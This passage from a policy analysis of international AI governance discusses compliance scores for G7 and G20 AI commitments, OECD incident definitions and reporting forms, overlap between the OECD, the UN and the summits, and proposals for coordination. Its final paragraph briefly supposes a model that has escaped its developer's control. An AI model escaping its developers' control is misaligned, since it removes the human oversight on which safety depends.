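The two scientific reports assess evidence and contain no promises, so the tests do not apply to them. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has a treaty, but the published accounts of it mention no reporting duties, penalties or rules on AI.

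None of the eight passes more than one test outright, whereas the Council of Europe's convention would pass two once in force. Governments have already provided for stronger consequences in the OECD's complaints procedure for multinational companies, so they know how to build something similar for AI if they want to.

### Do governments keep promises like these?

Two research groups at the University of Toronto have studied whether members keep the commitments they make at other summits, the G7 since 1996 and the G20 since 2008. They select some of the commitments from each summit, and analysts search public sources for what each member did afterwards. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The groups average the scores and convert the average, *S*, into a percentage with the formula 50 × (*S* + 1).

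For example, G7 leaders promised in 2025 to sustain investment in programmes that help smaller companies adopt AI. Six members scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average was 0.75, which converts to 88%. A member that has only started gets 50%, so the 88% is not the share of the promise that G7 members fulfilled.

The scores for AI commitments are high:

- **G7, 2025:** 88% for helping smaller companies adopt AI and 88% for using AI in energy systems and supply chains, according to van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*.
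- **G7, 2024:** 94% for making sure that AI promotes inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work (Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*).
- **G20, 2023:** 100% for working together to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI" (Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*).

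All 20 G20 members, including China, Russia and the United States, got full marks for keeping a promise to cooperate and talk, which shows how easy such a promise can be to keep. Raina and Batra's evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, and the General Assembly's adoption by consensus of the American-led resolution of 2024.

The scoring rules are generous too. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) does not require analysts to show that the summit caused a government's action. Reaffirming a promise in a speech or attending a meeting can count towards compliance. However, a member gets −1 if analysts find no evidence at all, so a government that acts without publicity may score too low.

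The way the groups select commitments to assess is another weakness. They prefer commitments that governments can measurably carry out within a year and for which information is available. This makes the work manageable, but it favours training programmes over long-term promises to prevent rare disasters. The G7 group assessed only 20 of the 148 commitments from 2025. According to Scott's *G7 France*, 70 of the 148 were on digital technology, and just over two thirds of those, or about 47, were on AI. The group assessed only two that were specifically about AI.

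None of the AI commitments in these studies was about the safety of frontier models. This was partly because leaders at the 2025 G7 summit mostly left the governance of leading models out of their discussions, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) found in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. The G20 group's next study, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025), did not assess any AI commitment.

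The overall American compliance scores may be more informative than the scores for AI commitments. Rudolph and MacKellar gave the United States 95% in December 2024 for that year's G7 commitments, but only 75% the following May, after Donald Trump returned to office. Wu and Kaur gave it 27% for the G20 commitments of November 2024, the lowest score of any member. Most of these commitments had nothing to do with AI, and the United States got full marks for the one on AI at work. But the scores suggest that a political promise may not survive a change of government. This is a serious weakness in texts meant to address risks that could last for decades.

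*Raising compliance with G20 commitments* identifies two likely ways to improve compliance: firmer wording, and meetings of ministers on the same subject. The AI summits have used less firm wording since Seoul.

### Do voluntary texts lead to laws or replace them?

Supporters of non-binding texts argue that such texts can work without penalties because companies and governments care about their reputations and copy each other's practices, and because legislators can later make the wording binding. There is good evidence that the wording spreads. The EU's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, and California now requires frameworks much like those that companies promised in Seoul.

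The evidence on whether reputational pressure makes companies keep their promises is mixed. The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish safety frameworks, but leading developers have since weakened their promises to pause. Such pressure seems to work better when the promise is easy to keep.

Critics argue that voluntary texts take the place of regulation. A government can endorse a declaration and tell voters that it has acted, while a company can tell legislators that it already follows a code. The UN's advisory body also criticised the existing system, writing in *Governing AI for Humanity* that accountability is "often notable for its absence" and that compliance "often rests on voluntarism".

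This is a fair description, but it does not prove that governments would have passed stricter laws without the voluntary texts. The Trump administration, for example, opposes global governance of AI on principle and would probably have rejected binding international rules with or without the New Delhi declaration. For now, there is better evidence that voluntary texts lead to laws, but it comes almost entirely from texts with precise wording that a legislator could copy, and the New Delhi declaration contains very little such wording.

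Better evidence could come from several places:

- **Records of how laws were made.** If voluntary texts replace regulation, companies and officials should often cite them as reasons to reject or weaken a bill. If they lead to regulation, the sponsors of bills should cite them as models. Both could happen with the same bill, so researchers would need to see which argument changed the result.
- **Comparisons between countries.** Researchers could check whether adherents to the OECD principles passed AI laws sooner than similar countries that had not adhered. They would have to allow for governments that adhered because they were already planning a law.
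- **Companies' behaviour when a promise becomes expensive.** Some Seoul signatories are subject to California's law or have signed the EU's code of practice, and others are not. If only the first group goes on publishing detailed frameworks, legal pressure is probably doing most of the work. If both groups do, reputation matters more than critics think.

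## Whether the forums divide the work or duplicate it

Defenders of the present arrangement usually describe a division of labour in which the OECD supplies definitions, data and methods, the summits bring leaders and companies together on the risks of frontier AI, and the UN supplies universal legitimacy and helps poorer countries build capacity. The OECD (2026) took a similar view in its submission to the Global Dialogue. It wanted the Dialogue to amplify existing work, including the OECD's own definitions, and to bring existing policy debates to a wider audience. This would give the UN a fairly small role and the OECD a large one.

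The idea that the forums divide the work fits the OECD, whose definition of an AI system is now in European law. It fits the summits badly, because their last two declarations barely mentioned frontier risk. The UN Security Council has since discussed that risk in more depth than either declaration did.

The UN has universal membership, but capacity-building is spread across many organisations. Britain's minister told the Geneva session that her country supports 13 AI labs and tools in more than 40 African languages, according to the UN transcript. China has promised training places through its own channels. The OECD's planned AI Policy Toolkit will help governments assess how well they follow the OECD principles, so a small ministry could soon have a third assessment to consider, alongside UNESCO's and UNDP's.

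The UN has also proposed work that the OECD was already doing. In an interim report, its advisory body suggested a public review of the world's AI policies at least every six months. The OECD (2024) replied that it had kept a database of such policies since 2018. The final report's seven recommendations did not include this review, so consultation may have prevented some duplication.

### One task in every forum: reporting AI incidents

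Incident reporting is a good test of the division of labour because it depends on shared definitions. A hospital in Brazil can learn from an AI failure in Canada only if someone records the failure in a form that others can find and compare.

The OECD did the groundwork. It set up an expert group in January 2023 and published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) in May of the following year. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

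- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, which includes near misses.

The OECD then designed a common form for incident reports. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) found 88 possible questions in four existing resources, three of them the OECD's own. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others.

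Only seven of the 29 questions are mandatory. They cover the title, a description, the AI system's part in the incident, the person reporting it, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are optional. This makes it easy for an outsider to report an incident, but a valid report could leave out whose product failed. Authorities that adopt the form can make more questions mandatory.

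The OECD also runs a public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. By late November 2026, the monitor listed about 19,290 incidents and hazards. According to Digital Watch, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said in New Delhi that media-reported incidents had risen from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025.

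Part of that increase probably reflects more coverage of AI rather than more harm, because the OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. News reports also miss failures inside companies that journalists never hear about, which may include the most important ones at frontier developers. The OECD planned to let people submit incidents directly, which would help if company staff did so.

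The other forums have mostly mentioned incidents without developing a system of their own.

| Forum or law | What it does about AI incidents | Link to the OECD's work |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | The code of conduct asks developers to share information about incidents | The code has no definition, but the OECD runs the questionnaire on how companies follow it |
| Summit series | Britain listed monitoring AI harms and incidents among the tasks of the institutes' network agreed at Seoul | No shared definition or form in the declarations |
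| UN General Assembly | The American-led resolution of 2024 encourages ways for users to report incidents | No definition |
| UN Scientific Panel | Uses incident data as evidence | Cites the OECD's monitor |
| UN Global Dialogue | Costa Rica proposed compatible reporting before the 2027 session | Not settled |
| EU AI Act | Requires reports of serious incidents | A similar list of harms, with a higher threshold for most of them |
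| California's Senate Bill 53 | Requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents | A separate definition |

The OECD leads, and several groups have reused its work. Tanner and colleagues report efforts to spread the OECD's incident categories alongside the updated Hiroshima framework. Even the OECD had not yet worked out how its incident form fitted with the Hiroshima questionnaire when it published the form.

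Campaigners and researchers outside government have also built on the OECD's work. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks that started from that work and covered what institutions would need to prevent and prepare for serious incidents.

Legislators have been less consistent. The EU's list of harms closely resembles the OECD's, and a European Commission official co-chaired the expert group behind the OECD form. According to Tanner and colleagues, California's reporting rules instead have four risk categories and draw on the state's own report on frontier AI and the International AI Safety Report. California took a different approach because it wanted to know about a few extreme events, while the OECD's definition covers everything from a biased hiring tool to a disaster. But a company may now have to classify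 the same failure differently for the EU and California.

Common reporting forms also do little for a country that cannot investigate the reports it receives. eTrade for all reported from Geneva that developing countries need help with incident reporting, as well as with evaluating and buying AI. No forum has clearly taken on the task of providing this help, although it calls for both the OECD's expertise and the UN's capacity-building.

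### Cooperation between the UN and the OECD

The UN and the OECD announced closer cooperation on AI in September 2024, during the summit that adopted the Global Digital Compact. The OECD (2024) said the two would focus on regular assessments of AI's risks and opportunities, based on scientific evidence. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said different policy bodies needed to work together more closely and "in real time".

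The results of the cooperation between the OECD and the UN are hard to find. In its review of 2024, *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*, the OECD promised updates in early 2025. The General Assembly then created a separate Scientific Panel with much the same task. The OECD's web page on its input to UN work on AI lists two written submissions and the resources that the Panel cited, but no joint assessment, which the Panel may have made unnecessary. The Panel still uses OECD data, so the cooperation has some practical value even if it amounts mainly to citation.

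Some people also link the forums by taking part in more than one. Jimena Viveros contributed to the OECD's incident form and served on the UN's advisory body. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also served on that body. He joined Cormann on a panel about AI safety in New Delhi and spoke at the Global Dialogue five months later. The two scientific reports share a chair and some advisers. Such people can tell one forum what another is doing, but they cannot commit either to anything. A small circle of experts may also carry the same assumptions from one meeting to the next.

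### The Dialogue of Dialogues

The UN devoted one of the last sessions in Geneva, the Dialogue of Dialogues, to the links between different efforts. The moderator asked Guy Ryder, the UN Under-Secretary-General for Policy, how the UN could connect them. Ryder replied that its great advantage was the legitimacy of universal membership. He said the G7, the G20 and various summits would continue to express their views, and the UN could be "a reference point and a gathering" for them. He also admitted that the UN had work to do to make its own activities coherent.

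Other forums could consult the UN's work as a reference point, but the UN would not coordinate them. Ryder did not suggest that they should report to it or seek its approval. That was realistic, because the UN has no authority over them.

The choice of speakers limited what the session could achieve. The opening speakers were the president of Iceland, the president of Microsoft and a representative of a civil society network. Ryder's fellow panellists were Namibia's technology minister, Tallinn and the head of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Nobody on the panel represented the OECD, the G7 or the host of the next AI summit, so the forums the UN hoped to connect could not respond. The panellists closed by sharing their hopes for 2027, including equity and urgency, but did not set up regular contact between the forums.

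An earlier session on safety was more useful on the practical problem, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser, described work with Southeast Asian countries to compare the Hiroshima framework with their own regional framework for advanced AI. They found some gaps but far more in common.

Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys was less optimistic. His company had tried to use AI to match requirements across different rules and found that the same word could mean different things. For transparency, he said, an ISO standard required a company to be able to explain its model, while the EU's AI Act required it to be able to provide evidence such as system logs. Both accounts are plausible, because voluntary frameworks written in general terms are easy to reconcile, but differences between rules become expensive when a company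 has to prove compliance.

### Regime complexes and forum shopping

Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) used the term to describe the institutions that set rules on who owns seeds and other genetic material from plants. Several treaties and organisations dealt with the subject, and none had authority over the rest.

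Raustiala and Victor argued that rules in a regime complex often conflict because different people negotiate them in different places. Negotiators use broad wording to try to avoid obvious conflicts, and the differences emerge when governments put the rules into practice. AI governance fits this description well. The OECD, UNESCO and G7 texts rarely contradict each other, partly because they are so general, while Infosys had difficulty with detailed requirements.

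A regime complex also allows forum shopping, which means choosing the institution most likely to serve one's interests. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, examined governments that could bring a trade complaint to the World Trade Organization or to a regional body. He argued that they thought beyond the immediate case and might prefer a regional ruling if they did not want the precedent to apply to all their trading partners.

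The AI forums do not settle disputes, so governments choose among them by membership and agenda. China uses both the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes, and its own organisation. The United States opposes the UN process but leads Pax Silica. Companies can be selective too. Meta and xAI published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit but have not answered the Hiroshima questionnaire.

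Forum shopping can still be useful because a government that cannot get a subject discussed in one forum can try another, as France did when it raised loss of control over AI at the Security Council.

### Should one body govern AI?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) sets out the main trade-offs, drawing on the history of other international institutions, including those for trade and the environment. A central body would have more political power, and it would be more efficient because governments could attend one set of meetings instead of many. But it might be slow and hard to reform, and it could struggle to set strict rules without driving countries away. Its effect on forum shopping and policy coordination would depend on its design.

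They concluded cautiously that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that being stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate institutions learned to organise themselves.

The case for a central body is strongest for frontier AI. If a dangerous model can do harm across borders, strict rules in most countries are of limited use while a developer can work in a country that has none. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whether each country's regulation of AI meets minimum standards. Certified countries could then refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips. This would give governments a material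 reason to comply, which no existing AI forum does.

However, this threat depends on the largest markets and chip suppliers taking part. The American government rejects global governance of AI, and an organisation without the United States and China would leave out most frontier development. A body weak enough for both to accept today might be the bad institution that Cihon and colleagues warned about.

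In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) prefer to strengthen existing institutions. They argue that rivalry between states and disagreement over priorities make an ambitious new body unlikely, and that better coordination would also suit a technology that changes quickly.

The best argument for several forums is that one can continue the work when another fails. The OECD kept collecting company reports after G7 leaders stopped mentioning them. The United States is leaving UNESCO but still adheres to the OECD principles. When the summits largely dropped severe risk from their declarations, the UN's Scientific Panel wrote about it. With only one organisation, a change in its priorities or the loss of its largest member would have left fewer alternatives.

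Overlap mainly burdens governments with few staff. It also does not guarantee that someone will do the difficult work. For example, eight outputs and bodies have not produced a common threshold at which a company must stop developing or releasing a model.

On balance, the case for one central body is good in principle but weak at present. A single set of definitions would be easier to achieve than a central body, and the OECD has already done much of the work on one. Frontier safety needs an agreement among the few countries and companies that can build the most capable models, whether or not a new organisation administers it.

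### The UN as coordinator

One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, and not to write new frameworks. Camelli and de Mooij want governments to consider three models for this coordination: a council, a mechanism between agencies, or an observatory. They would put the options in an annex to a larger "roadmap" for AI governance.

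One argument for a single framework is that areas such as climate change and health advanced only when governments combined their scattered efforts. Climate change is a doubtful example. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) described a loose collection of institutions and argued that it could be more flexible and adaptable than one comprehensive regime.

The General Assembly could approve a UN coordinating body but could not make the other forums follow it. The members of UNESCO, the ITU and the OECD would each have to agree to a formal role for their organisation, and the G7 presidency and each summit host could decline to take part. American opposition would therefore matter in these forums as well as in the General Assembly.

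An observatory would need the least agreement because it would only collect information. But the OECD already has one, with more than 2,200 policy initiatives from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations. A UN version would be worthwhile if it used that database and helped countries missing from it add their policies, but starting another database would clearly duplicate the OECD's work.

Governments at the 2027 Dialogue could take a smaller first step by recommending the OECD's incident form. India and Brazil had a say in the form through GPAI, which approved it in December 2024. China and most African countries did not, and they would reasonably want to propose changes before accepting it.

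### A permanent secretariat for the summits

The AI summits could also have a small permanent staff, mainly to keep a list of past promises, ask governments and companies what they had done, and give each new host the results. This would address the summits' weakness on reporting without giving anyone power to impose penalties.

The arrangement would not need a treaty. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the next two hosts, could start it together if a few governments paid for it. Other governments and companies would have to agree to answer the questions, and later hosts would have to keep the office.

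Agreeing on where to put a secretariat would be difficult. The OECD has suitable staff and already runs GPAI, but China is not a member of either. The United States would probably object to a UN office. Britain coordinates the network of testing institutes, but a British secretariat would look less neutral. Summit hosts also benefit from the present system, because they can choose a new theme without explaining what happened to the last one. Even so, a small office that published a yearly list of promises and responses would be the easiest of these proposals to carry out.

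### A summit only on frontier risk

A smaller summit could return to the risks of frontier AI, the subject of the Bletchley Park summit, and leave development, jobs and access to other meetings. It would need the United States, China, the leading companies, and governments with strong testing institutes. Without the United States and China, it could produce good technical advice but would have little effect on most frontier developers.

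The United States and China could use a small summit to work on specific problems before wider talks at the UN. Participants could also discuss the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed, which are too technical for the Global Dialogue.

The objection to a small summit is that its results would affect everyone. Tallinn pointed out in Geneva that countries without a say in frontier AI are exposed to its risks "just like everyone else". A small summit could partly answer this by publishing its evidence and reporting to the Global Dialogue, but other countries would still have no vote on what it agreed.

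Some of this work already happens unofficially. AI Safety Connect, a group that promotes cooperation on frontier safety, meets every six months, at each AI summit and during the General Assembly. At its New Delhi session in February 2026, the moderator asked Cormann about an international centre for responding to AI incidents. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) suggests that closer sharing of information about failures and near misses could develop into such a centre.

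Incidents would be a sensible first subject for an official frontier summit as well. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, and both governments would benefit from hearing quickly about a model that has escaped its developer's control. They would need to agree on which events to report and how soon, a much smaller commitment than stopping the training of a model.
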